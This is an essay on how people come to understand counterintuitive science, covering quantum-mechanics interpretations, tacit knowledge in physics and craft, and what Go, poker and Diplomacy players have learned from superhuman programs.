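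Alice can't use entanglement to send a message, because half of Bob's photons pass whatever she does. But people who accept the results have to give up something that seems obvious. They can deny that the photons have definite properties before anyone measures them, or accept that distant events can influence each other. A few physicists instead reject the assumption that the choice of angles is independent of the photons' properties. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) examines that assumption.

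Mermin points out that correlation alone isn't mysterious. Someone who finds a left-hand glove in her pocket knows that she left the right-hand one at home. Correlations are strange only when they are too strong for any such explanation. He suspected that people find these stronger correlations hard to accept because assumptions about cause and effect are built deep into thought and language. If he is right, the intuition that CHSH contradicts is much more general than a child's theory of weight or motion.

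### Whether a theory has to be picturable

The founders of quantum mechanics disagreed about what it would take to understand it. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (Luo, 2024) summarises the dispute, drawing on a history by the philosopher Henk de Regt. Werner Heisenberg's theory of 1925 used matrices, tables of numbers that most physicists had never worked with. It related observable quantities, such as the frequency and brightness of the light an atom emits, and gave no picture of the atom's interior. A year later Erwin Schrödinger described the atom with waves, using a familiar kind of equation. He argued that his theory gave real understanding because people could visualise it.

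Wolfgang Pauli replied that matrices seemed unintelligible only because they were new and that physicists would understand the theory once they got used to it. Heisenberg adopted this view. In 1927 he wrote that we understand a theory when we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have checked that it never leads to contradictions.

Neither side won outright. Schrödinger's waves were also hard to picture, because the wave for two electrons exists in six dimensions, three for each electron. Heisenberg brought back ideas that people could visualise, and students now learn a combination of both theories. In *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories*, de Regt concludes that visualising a theory can help people understand it but isn't necessary. It helped considerably here. According to de Regt, even Niels Bohr, Heisenberg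 and Pauli found it difficult to explain anything with matrices, whereas physicists could soon explain a wide range of phenomena with waves.

Bohr thought that "wave" and "particle" are concepts from physics at everyday scales, and that any one experiment can reveal only wave behavior or particle behavior. He and Heisenberg also held that an unobserved particle has no definite properties. Later physicists combined the two men's views, which did not always match, into the *Copenhagen interpretation*.

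Four decades after the dispute, Richard Feynman, one of the theory's most skilful users, said that "nobody really understands quantum mechanics". He had explained elsewhere that even experts don't understand it as they would like to, because all human experience and intuition come from large objects. Feynman's remarks are good evidence that quantum mechanics lay outside people's intuition, as the argument from precedent requires. But they are also evidence against the premise that people came to grasp it, if grasping means more than being able to use it.

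### How interpretation left the classroom

Physics students in the 1930s heard a good deal about what quantum mechanics might mean. *Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser, 2020) describes how Robert Oppenheimer's lectures at Berkeley discussed probability and uncertainty at length before he did any practical calculations. Caltech students kept notebooks of their oral exam questions, which included the physical meaning of the wavefunction (a particle's amplitudes for every possible position) and the nature of observation. In 1953, a student who had prepared for such questions complained that his work on paradoxes was "of no use in the exam", because his examiners had asked for standard calculations.

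The number of physics students had risen sharply after the war. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) reported that American doctorates in physics grew twice as fast as those in all other fields combined. He also compared lecture notes from courses of different sizes and found that lecturers with classes three times as large spent about one-fifth the share of their time on conceptual puzzles. Lothar Nordheim, who taught a dozen students at Duke in 1950, spent two lectures on the experiment in which electrons pass through two slits. Freeman Dyson, who had nearly three times as many students at Cornell, told them he would not follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy".

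Two physicists who had studied with Oppenheimer at Berkeley in the 1930s wrote very different textbooks. Leonard Schiff introduced Schrödinger's equation on page 21 and included many calculation problems. David Bohm discussed the conceptual difficulties first and reached the equation on page 191. Reviewers praised both books, but Schiff's became the standard text. Bohm's did not get a second edition in his lifetime, though politics was probably a major reason, since he lost his post and left the country after refusing to name names to a congressional committee. Kaiser counted 6,261 problems in 33 American graduate textbooks published between 1949 and 1979. Only about 10% of the problems required students to discuss something in words.

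When Mermin, a graduate student at Harvard in this period, asked what the theory meant, his professors told him that he would never get a doctorate if he let such questions distract him. In his 1989 column he summed up the Copenhagen interpretation as "Shut up and calculate!" Many people attribute the phrase to Feynman. In *Could Feynman Have Said This?* (2004), Mermin wrote that he had found no evidence for this, and doubted that someone who admitted to being nervous about quantum mechanics would have brushed off other people's questions. But in notes for his own graduate course, which Kaiser quotes, Feynman did call such questions philosophical and unnecessary for the progress of physics.

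Kaiser's evidence is a correlation, and wartime work on practical problems may also have changed what physicists thought worth teaching. But class size also explains why discussion questions returned to textbooks when enrolments collapsed around 1970. In 1972 such questions made up 40% of Stanford's main graduate examination, nearly double their share in the previous decade. Class size also explains why textbooks in France, West Germany and Austria, which had no such enrolment boom, kept their long chapters on interpretation throughout. The American revival may have had other causes too, since the first experimental tests of Bell's idea also date from the early 1970s.

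Students in the crowded classes became extremely good at calculating. Kaiser notes that later editions of Schiff's book set beginning graduate students problems that leading physicists could not have solved ten or twenty years earlier. Interpretation was therefore neglected partly because of a choice about what to teach, and physicists' silence about it does not show that people are incapable of understanding more.

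### What physicists believe

In 2025 the journal *Nature* e-mailed a survey to over 15,000 people who had recently published work involving quantum mechanics, and opened it to those attending a centenary meeting. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reports the 1,101 responses. The most popular interpretations were:

| Interpretation | Main idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
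| Copenhagen | A particle has no definite properties until someone measures them | 36% |
| Epistemic | The state describes information, not the particle itself | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe | 15% |
| Pilot wave | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The state settles on one result by itself, following a modified equation | 4% |
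| Relational | A state describes only how one system relates to another | 4% |

Only 24% of respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct. The others called theirs adequate, or just the best they knew of. Respondents also disagreed about the wavefunction, which 47% considered a mathematical tool and 36% a partial or complete representation of reality.

Another question was about electrons that reach a screen through two slits, a setup much like the photon with two routes. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that 31% said an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 14% said it does not and 48% said that the question has no meaning.

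Some respondents who chose the same interpretation gave conflicting answers to the follow-up questions. The physicist Renato Renner took this to mean that many researchers use the theory without thinking much about its meaning. He added that there is nothing wrong with this, and that nobody would have built a quantum computer if everyone were like him.

At most about 7% of the people *Nature* e-mailed took part, and those who care about interpretation were probably more likely to answer. The many-worlds option also wrongly included a different interpretation, consistent histories, so its 15% share may be slightly too high. Copenhagen's share has varied widely in smaller polls. For example, it was 27% among 48 people at a 1997 workshop, according to *Has Anything Changed?* (2025), but 60% among 30 people in a recent poll that *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics*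 (2025) describes. Such small, self-selected groups can't show whether opinion is shifting.

Many physicists have no preferred interpretation of quantum mechanics. Sivasundaram and Nielsen (2016), in *Surveying the Attitudes of Physicists Concerning Foundational Issues of Quantum Mechanics*, wrote to 1,234 physicists at eight universities, and 149 replied. Of these, 39% preferred the Copenhagen interpretation and 36% had no preference. Only a minority knew the main concepts in the debate, although a clear majority thought interpreting theories is important. In the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), "no opinion" got 33% of 81 votes, more than any interpretation.

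More reflection might not produce agreement. In *Nature*'s survey, people who had researched philosophy or the foundations of the theory were the least likely to choose the Copenhagen interpretation, at 20%. But MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes a poll in which 33 leading thinkers on these questions also disagreed widely.

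### What advanced students get wrong

Students can misunderstand quantum mechanics in ways unrelated to the dispute over its meaning. *Review of Student Difficulties in Upper-Level Quantum Mechanics* (Singh and Marshman, 2015) found that many students in advanced courses lack a working understanding of the basic concepts. Results varied widely among students, whatever the university, textbook or teacher. Students often had trouble telling closely related concepts apart and making sense of the formalism. The review compares these difficulties to those found in introductory courses, where students can solve mechanics problems but still have wrong ideas about force.

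For example, students can easily confuse a state of definite energy with a state of definite position, because in each state the result of one kind of measurement is certain. If nothing disturbs them, a particle with a definite energy keeps the same probabilities for ever, while a particle just found in one place quickly spreads out. A student who confuses the two states may expect the second particle to stay where it was found, and supporters of every interpretation in the table would agree that she is wrong.

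Education researchers have designed lessons to address such errors. *Challenges in addressing student difficulties with time-development of two-state quantum systems* (2024) tests a sequence of multiple-choice questions about how the simplest quantum systems change over time, in both virtual and in-person classes. *Using multiple representations to improve student understanding of quantum states* (2025) uses several ways of writing the same state, such as a list of amplitudes or a curve showing the amplitude at every position. Lessons like these can teach students how to use the symbols without settling what the symbols describe.

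Students form their own ideas about what particles are doing even when a course leaves out interpretation. Where teachers say little about the subject, those ideas tend to be more like everyday physics. A lecturer who skips interpretation to save time may therefore leave her students with the intuitions that the CHSH test contradicts.

### Foreseeing results without calculating

De Regt turned Heisenberg's 1927 idea into a general criterion, by which scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. Physicists who work with quantum mechanics often meet this criterion, which is close to the second grade of grasp, understanding.

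One example is *tunnelling*, in which a particle gets through a barrier that it doesn't have enough energy to cross. Inside the barrier its amplitude shrinks by the same fraction with every further step, so the chance of getting through is roughly

e^(−2κL), where κ = √(2m(V − E)) / ħ

Here L is the width of the barrier, m the particle's mass, V − E the energy it lacks and ħ a constant of nature. For an electron that lacks one electronvolt (a typical energy for electrons in atoms), the chance is about 0.6% if the barrier is half a nanometre wide and 0.004% if it is one nanometre wide.

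A physicist can predict how the chance of tunnelling will change without these numbers. Doubling the barrier's width squares the chance, so a small chance becomes tiny. A proton is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron, so it would practically never get through the same barrier. She can also apply the idea to radioactive decay in which a fragment of an atomic nucleus escapes by tunnelling. Fragments with more energy have less of a barrier to get through, so they should escape much sooner. Polonium-212 emits fragments with about twice the energy of those from uranium-238, and its half-life is less than a millionth of a second, compared with 4.5 billion years for uranium-238.

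She can judge energy levels in a similar way. An electron in a narrow box behaves like the wave on a guitar string, which has to fit a whole number of half-waves between its ends. The possible energies are

Eₙ = n²h² / (8mL²), with n = 1, 2, 3, …

where L is now the width of the box and h another constant. Squeezing the electron into half the width shortens its waves by half and makes every energy four times as large. The gaps between the levels grow too, so she would expect smaller boxes to give off light of higher energy. This is why tiny crystals called quantum dots glow blue when they are small and red when they are larger.

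By this criterion, good physicists understand quantum mechanics, but many of the students in Singh and Marshman's review do not. Whether someone meets the criterion can depend on their training, but *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* (2018) argues that researchers can still test objectively whether particular scientists meet it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt offers the criterion as a sufficient condition, so there may be other ways to understand a theory.

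### Whether foreseeing is enough

De Regt holds that people understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory they understand, provided that the theory is consistent and fits the evidence. Luo objects that quantum mechanics meets these conditions, so physicists should have nothing left to understand about it. That would make it hard to say what work on interpretations is for, or why so many physicists still agree with Feynman that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

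De Regt thinks Feynman meant that experts understand the theory but struggle to see how to understand the world if the theory is true. Luo replies that this doesn't remove the conflict, because de Regt also claims that physicists use the theory to understand quantum phenomena, which are part of the world.

The CHSH test is a harder case for de Regt than tunnelling. A physicist can see without calculating that the sum will fall as the entanglement gets weaker, and that it can't exceed 2 once the entanglement is gone. But if someone asks her how measurements on two distant photons come to agree so often, her answer will depend on her interpretation. She may describe a faster-than-light influence or branching worlds, or she may refuse the question. Those who think explaining a result means describing what produced it will conclude that she can't explain this one.

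In 1989 Mermin thought it foolish to demand any explanation of a result beyond the fact that the calculation gives it, though he said his view kept changing. Earlier physics partly supports his view. Isaac Newton could not say how the sun pulls on the Earth across empty space, and many of his contemporaries found the idea absurd. Yet people used his theory to explain the tides and predict the return of a comet, and few would say they understood neither.

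So skilled physicists have more than working use of quantum mechanics, even though they have no agreed account of what it describes. That is enough for many purposes. Someone auditing an AI model, for example, has to predict how it will behave in new cases, and the tunnelling example shows that people can learn to do this with a very strange theory. But 86% of respondents to *Nature*'s survey thought it worthwhile to look for a physical or intuitive interpretation, and Bell's work is a good reason to agree with them. He had studied the pilot-wave theory, noticed that it relies on instantaneous influences between distant particles, and wondered whether any theory that gives particles definite properties could avoid them. Teachers in the crowded lecture halls of the 1950s would probably have discouraged a student from pursuing that question.

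## Tacit knowledge: what worked problems, notation and apprenticeship pass on

Physics students in the crowded lecture halls of the 1950s heard little about what quantum mechanics means, but they learned to calculate extremely well by solving hundreds of problems. No textbook gave them complete rules for solving these problems. Much of what they learned was *tacit knowledge*, which people show in practice but have not put, or cannot put, fully into words. If people need this kind of knowledge to learn counterintuitive science, a clear written description of an AI model's concept may not be enough to teach it.

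### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea well known in the 1950s and 1960s. His starting point, quoted in infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, was that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to the left steers to the left, and the curve keeps her upright if its radius is

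r = v² / (g tan θ)

Here v is her speed, θ the angle at which she leans and g the acceleration of a falling object, 9.8 metres per second squared. If she leans by 5°, she needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres at 5 metres per second, and about 7 metres at half that speed. Cyclists steer these curves without knowing the formula, and memorising it won't stop a beginner from falling off.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge is merely unsaid. According to Commoncog, people leave it unsaid because they don't know how to express it or don't want to. A cook may also leave out of a recipe that the butter should be soft, because everyone in her kitchen knows that. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like keeping one's balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge comes only from belonging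 to a group. A cyclist in heavy traffic has to judge when drivers will give way, and the customs differ between cities and change over time. According to Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Collins locates this kind in society rather than in any one person.

A better manual can supply knowledge that people simply haven't stated, but it can't teach someone to balance, as the bicycle formula shows, or to follow customs that keep changing.

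### Seeing a new problem as a solved one

Thomas Kuhn noticed that physics students often say they have understood a chapter perfectly but can't solve the problems at the end of it. Newton's law, *F* = *ma*, doesn't specify what to write for *F*. For a falling stone, it is the stone's weight, *mg*; for a pendulum at an angle θ to the vertical, the force along its path is *mg* sin θ. Kuhn thought students learn to find the right form from *exemplars*, solved problems that show how to apply a theory, rather than from another rule.

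Suppose a student has worked out how fast a ball is moving after it drops from a height *h*. The ball has exchanged energy of position, *mgh*, for energy of motion, ½*mv*², so

v = √(2gh)

In the next problem, the student has to find how fast water leaves a small hole 1.25 metres below the surface of a barrel. This looks different from the falling ball because no drop of water falls from the surface to the hole. But in any short time, a thin layer disappears from the top and the same amount of water leaves through the hole, so the energy changes as if that layer had fallen. Once the student sees that the two problems are alike, she can reuse the formula and get about 5 metres per second. In Kuhn's own example, Daniel Bernoulli analysed flowing water in the 18th century by treating it like a pendulum that Christiaan Huygens had already studied.

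People with more training seem to notice different similarities between problems. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight undergraduates and eight doctoral students to sort 24 mechanics problems. The undergraduates tended to put inclined-plane problems together, while the doctoral students grouped problems by the principle that solves them, such as the conservation of energy. The doctoral students may have been better at this from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that solving problems gave them the skill.

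Nineteenth-century Cambridge trained mathematicians almost entirely through problems. Private coaches, of whom Edward Routh was the most successful, used graded exercises and timed practice to prepare small groups for a highly competitive written examination. In *Masters of Theory* (2003), the historian Andrew Warwick argues that this training shaped both what graduates could calculate and how they read new physics.

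Einstein's special theory of relativity is his main example. Many Cambridge physicists had learned to explain matter by electric charges in an ether, a substance thought to fill all space. Ebenezer Cunningham, one of the first people there to work with Einstein's equations, read them as an addition to that theory and kept a form of the ether. He had no trouble with the mathematics, but he treated the new problem like the ones he had already solved. Arthur Eddington learned the general theory from papers and letters that the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter sent him during the First World War. He then taught it at Cambridge, where it became examination material. So an exceptionally well-prepared reader could learn a strange theory largely from documents, but most of Eddington's students had him to teach them.

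### Building a laser from a paper

Trying to build something from a written description is a direct way to test it. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories building a new kind of gas laser, and interviewed staff at the North American laboratories that had helped them. The laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970, worked at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to turn into a spark instead of spreading evenly through the gas.

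Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even when these included unpublished reports, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had a member who had spent time at one. People twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

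Even people who had built working lasers didn't always know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make. A third filed them roughly to shape using templates, an American group used pieces of aluminium banister rail, and both groups' lasers worked. The missing knowledge was that builders could ignore an instruction that seemed important.

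Some of the failures occurred because competing laboratories withheld information. One scientist told Collins that he gave visitors the truth "but not the whole truth". These failures don't show that the knowledge was impossible to write down, because a franker paper would have helped. Collins also admits that he chose a case that suited his argument, a new field in which much of the skill was visible in the equipment.

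### How much grease

His later study involved a measurement. A crystal rings when someone strikes it, and its *quality factor*, or Q, indicates how slowly the ringing dies away:

time for the vibration to halve ≈ 0.22 × Q / vibrations per second

Vladimir Braginsky's group in Moscow had reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire, a promising material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. At 40,000 vibrations a second, the ringing of a crystal with a Q of 400 million takes about 37 minutes to fall by half. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million, at which the ringing falls by half in less than five minutes.

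The difficulty was to hang the crystal from a thread without losing energy to the thread. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They still didn't get a high value. Checkhov returned in June 1999, and after another week they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

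The Russians had already written in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touches the crystal, but they hadn't said how much to use. Too much grease makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. The Glasgow team learned to judge the amount by watching Checkhov, who sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The book also included a drawing with a very short thread, but readers could easily assume it wasn't to scale.

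The visitors from Glasgow also learned patience. They had tended to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days. They had never seen a high value themselves, but they kept trying after many failures, partly because they had worked with him and trusted him. Collins recommends that scientists publish how many attempts a result took, so that others know how long to persist.

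An editorial in Nature tells the story of the grease and describes tacit knowledge as know-how that people can pass on only through direct contact. That definition is too strong for this case. An Australian group briefly reported obtaining the Russian result independently, with tungsten wire. Much of the knowledge stayed tacit only until somebody noticed that it mattered, and anyone can now read about the grease in Collins's article.

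### What a diagram adds to an integral

Good notation can guide people towards the right next step, much as an experienced colleague would. Feynman diagrams, the line drawings that Richard Feynman introduced in 1948, are a famous example. He designed them for quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electric charge, in which electrons repel one another by exchanging photons.

To find the chance that two electrons scatter off each other, physicists add up an amplitude for every way it can happen. The electrons can exchange one photon, two or more. Kaiser describes in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* how one of Werner Heisenberg's students attempted the first set of corrections in the 1930s and faced hundreds of terms, some several lines long. He could easily have left one out or confused it with another.

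In Feynman's scheme, each part of a drawing stands for one factor:

| Part of the diagram | Factor |
|---|---|
| Straight line from point 1 to point 5 | K(5,1), the amplitude for an electron to go from 1 to 5 |
| Wavy line between points 5 and 6 | δ(5,6), the amplitude for a photon to go between them |
| Point where the lines meet | eγ, the electron's charge and a set of matrices for its spin |

In the simplest diagram, electrons start at points 1 and 2, exchange a photon between points 5 and 6, and end at points 3 and 4. Apart from a constant, its amplitude is

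e² ∬ K(3,5) γ K(5,1) δ(5,6) K(4,6) γ K(6,2) d5 d6

The integral signs mean that the physicist adds up this product for every place and time at which points 5 and 6 could lie.

The integral contains everything in the diagram, but diagrams help a physicist work out which integrals to write. With two photons there are nine, and she can find them by drawing every different way to connect the lines. A missing or repeated case is much easier to spot in a row of drawings than in pages of algebra, where she would have to trace which factors share the number 5. She can also estimate a diagram's importance before calculating anything. Each extra photon adds two meeting points, which contribute a factor of e², about 1/137 in suitable units, so she can usually ignore complicated diagrams unless she needs great accuracy.

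In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll used the diagrams to calculate how strongly an electron responds to a magnetic field. Their result was 1.001147, where the older theory gave exactly 1. Seven years later other physicists found that they had miscalculated one of the terms the diagrams had helped them list, and the value is now close to 1.001160. By 2006 a calculation in the same theory involved 891 diagrams with eight meeting points each, according to Merzbacher (2006) in *Drawing Theories Apart*.

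### How the diagrams spread and changed

When Feynman presented his diagrams at a meeting of 28 theorists in 1948, nobody seemed able to follow him. Freeman Dyson, who had spent months discussing the method with him, published step-by-step rules in 1949, before Feynman's own papers on it appeared. But Kaiser finds that these rules weren't enough on their own to spread the method.

Dyson taught the use of Feynman diagrams in person at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he and 11 other young theorists shared an office for several months. They then took jobs around the country and taught their own students. Between 1949 and 1954, they and the people they taught wrote more than four-fifths of the articles that used the diagrams in the main American physics journal. All but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman. At the University of Pennsylvania, which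 had nobody from this network, a student who wanted to use the diagrams was advised to change his topic or leave graduate school.

People who cared about these problems were also more likely to seek out Dyson and his colleagues, so Kaiser's figures don't prove that contact was necessary. The Soviet Union is a better test, because the Cold War kept its physicists away from American colleagues whatever their interests. Few of them used the diagrams until they began meeting Americans again in the mid-1950s. A handful learned from publications alone and could calculate in one standard way, but they didn't develop the improvised uses that spread among people who worked together. It seems that physicists could learn a standard calculation from articles, but depended more on contact to learn how to apply the diagrams to new cases.

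Physicists could share the diagrams and pass them on successfully without agreeing on what they meant, and people who learned in different places used them differently. Students at Cornell drew diagrams that looked like one another's and unlike those at Columbia or Chicago. In the theory of nuclear forces, the factor for each extra exchange was between 7 and 57, not 1/137, so complicated diagrams should matter most and could not be ignored. Feynman warned Enrico Fermi in 1951 not to believe any calculation of nuclear forces that used the diagrams. Yet more than half of the articles in Kaiser's count applied them to nuclear physics. Some physicists used them as pictures of collisions or to keep track of new particles. In Berkeley, Geoffrey Chew's group wanted to build a new theory on the diagrams and discard the one from which Dyson had derived them.

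### One minute of instruction

Hatcheries need to separate female chicks from males on the day they hatch, because males lay no eggs. Professionals look at a bump the size of a pinhead for less than a second and are right more than 98% of the time. They often say they have no idea how they decide, according to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002). The five professionals in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) estimated that they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and between two and six years to reach their best.

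Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important spot in 18 photographs. They saw that the bump was usually rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. They then put this on a single page, with simple drawings, and tested it on people who had never sexed a chick:

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
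| Novices who read the page for about a minute | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who read nothing | 59% | 54% |
| Professionals | 72% | not retested |

After reading the page, the novices also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that their novices could match the professionals in a hatchery. The photographs showed unusually difficult chicks, and professionals normally handle a live bird and gently press the bump to see its shape. The researchers also gave the page to people at one university and not to people at another, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the improvement was large, and reading the page took only a minute.

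This is good evidence that tacit skill doesn't always take a long apprenticeship. None of the professionals remembered seeing such drawings during their training. They had practised on live birds while experts checked their answers, so the most useful rule had gone unstated for decades. Much of their later practice was on rare types, where the simple rule helps less. A researcher who extracts a visual concept from an AI model might therefore save people a lot of time by telling them where to look, though they would probably still need practice with exceptions.

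### Whether the opponents have to die

If new ideas depend on skills that people learn while they are young, older scientists may never adopt those ideas. Max Planck, the physicist who started quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because its opponents are persuaded (as quoted by Hektoen International).

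In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this by studying how British scientists responded to evolution in the ten years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The small minority who still rejected evolution after 1869 were almost ten years older on average, so Hektoen International slightly overstates the result when it reports that age had no influence on acceptance. Among those who changed their minds, older scientists did so about as quickly as younger ones. Argument and evidence converted most of the opponents within their lifetimes.

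Other cases don't follow a single pattern. The first chemists to accept Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory were middle-aged men who knew him well, according to the sociologist H. Gilman McCann, and younger chemists took the lead only after 1785. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the continents move, sooner than younger ones. Established physicists also soon took quantum theory seriously because it explained a surprising experimental result, according to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014).

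Deaths can still change who works on a subject. Science 2.0's *For New Science To Live Old Scientists Must Die* describes a study of 452 prominent life scientists who died while still active. After their deaths, newcomers to their fields published 8.6% more papers and their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer. Perhaps the newcomers had stayed away because a close group of colleagues influenced journals and grants. The study measured who published, not whether anyone changed their mind, so it supports a weaker claim than Planck's.

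The spread of Feynman's diagrams fits Planck's claim better than the spread of Darwinism does. More than 80% of the authors who took up the diagrams were still students or in their first research posts, and Kaiser writes that older physicists "simply did not 're-tool'". But they could avoid the new method without rejecting the new results. A geologist could accept that continents move and carry on mapping rocks, whereas a theorist had to practise for months to use the diagrams. Individuals can apparently change their beliefs at any age, but a new skill may spread mainly through a new generation. Experienced specialists might likewise accept that a concept from an AI model works and leave it to their students to learn to use it.

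### Someone who already has the skill

The first people to acquire a skill have no one to copy. Feynman struggled for years to find a consistent way of calculating. The Canadian team built its laser by trial and error, although others had assured the team that the principle couldn't work. Trial and error was possible because the team could see at once whether the laser worked. Chick sexers can similarly check a doubtful case by cutting the bird open.

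Those who came later could learn much faster, but they usually relied on a person who had already mastered the skill. The laser builders needed someone with a working laser, and Checkhov had measured many crystals before he went to Glasgow. Even the one-page guide to sexing chicks depended on Carlson to point to the right spot. When researchers first extract a concept from a superhuman system, only that system has used it, so there may be no person who can teach them.

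## What people have learned so far from superhuman systems

Without a human teacher, people can still study a superhuman program's moves, its estimates of who is winning and, if its owner allows, its internal numbers. Professional Go players have improved using only the moves and estimates. In a small experiment, four chess grandmasters also seem to have learned from ideas that researchers found in a program's internal numbers.

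People may learn a *new weighting* or a *new concept* in this way. A new weighting changes how much something counts or when it applies, but the learner already has all the concepts involved. For example, a house buyer may learn to care less about the kitchen and more about the roof. A new concept lets the learner pick out something she couldn't before, as when a child learns to distinguish density from weight. Imaginary numbers were a new concept, so learning a new weighting from a machine is weaker evidence that people could learn something equally strange from one.

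### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team. He recalled that players learn to use this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some people thought the program's operator had made a mistake. Players already had the concept of a shoulder hit, so they learned to weigh it differently.

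The later program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. During 40 days of training, it discovered the standard corner sequences people use, called *joseki*, then replaced some of them with sequences people didn't know. According to Silver, the new sequences are now the norm in top-level competition. But a player can copy a joseki without knowing why it works, so this shows only that people can use the new sequences.

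In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues tested whether professionals had become better players or were only copying programs' moves. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of human play had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

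Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made the game different from every earlier one in their data. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

Shin and colleagues still found the improvement when they excluded the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total. They also found it in moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games differ from every earlier game by move 21. The improvement also appeared in replies to an opponent who had just played a move other than the program's choice. A player who had only memorised whole sequences would not have known what to play in such positions.

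These tests don't rule out all copying. A player may remember the program's second choice, which would not count as a match. She can also replay a memorised corner sequence (joseki) even if the rest of the board is new. But it would be hard to explain the whole improvement by copying, and after 66 years of almost no improvement, the timing makes a cause other than the programs unlikely.

### Poker and Diplomacy

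Poker players learned to make bets they had thought foolish. With $100 in the pot, a human usually bets between $25 and $100. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into the same pot. Someone who calls a $50 bet risks $50 to win $150, so she needs to be ahead only a quarter of the time. To call a $10,000 bet, she needs to be ahead almost half the time, and she can't easily tell whether she is.

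Noam Brown, who led the team behind Libratus, said in an interview that good players had ignored such *overbets* because they associated them with bad players. After losing to the program, experts said they would use the bets more, and Brown reports that overbets have become much more popular in high-stakes games. This is another new weighting, because players already knew how to make a huge bet and learned when it is profitable.

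Diplomacy is a board game about European powers before the First World War. Meta built a program called Diplodocus to play a version in which players can't talk to each other. It often gave up areas that humans would do anything to defend and seized others that were easier to hold. Once, playing England, it abandoned its entire homeland and later reconquered it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player whose account Dharna and colleagues publish, now does something similar on a smaller scale. When under attack, he pushes into Scandinavia or Iberia instead of protecting his home centres. He says this helped him match the program's results for much of one tournament.

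Zijlstra still refuses to copy the program's opening for Germany, which depends entirely on an alliance with France. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. He seems to understand the strategy but reject it because he has a different aim. If researchers measured learning only by how often people adopt a program's moves, they would wrongly conclude that he had not learned this one.

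### A search inside AlphaZero

All these people learned from what programs did. In his review of *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan says Go players can review a game more easily by comparing the programs' estimates for different moves and studying the continuations they recommend. But he didn't know of anyone who had learned something new about Go by looking inside the networks. Nobody seemed to know whether the networks had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of Go that mathematicians have worked out properly. He thought Go was a good test of microscope AI, though he wasn't sure how hard anyone had tried to learn from the networks this way.

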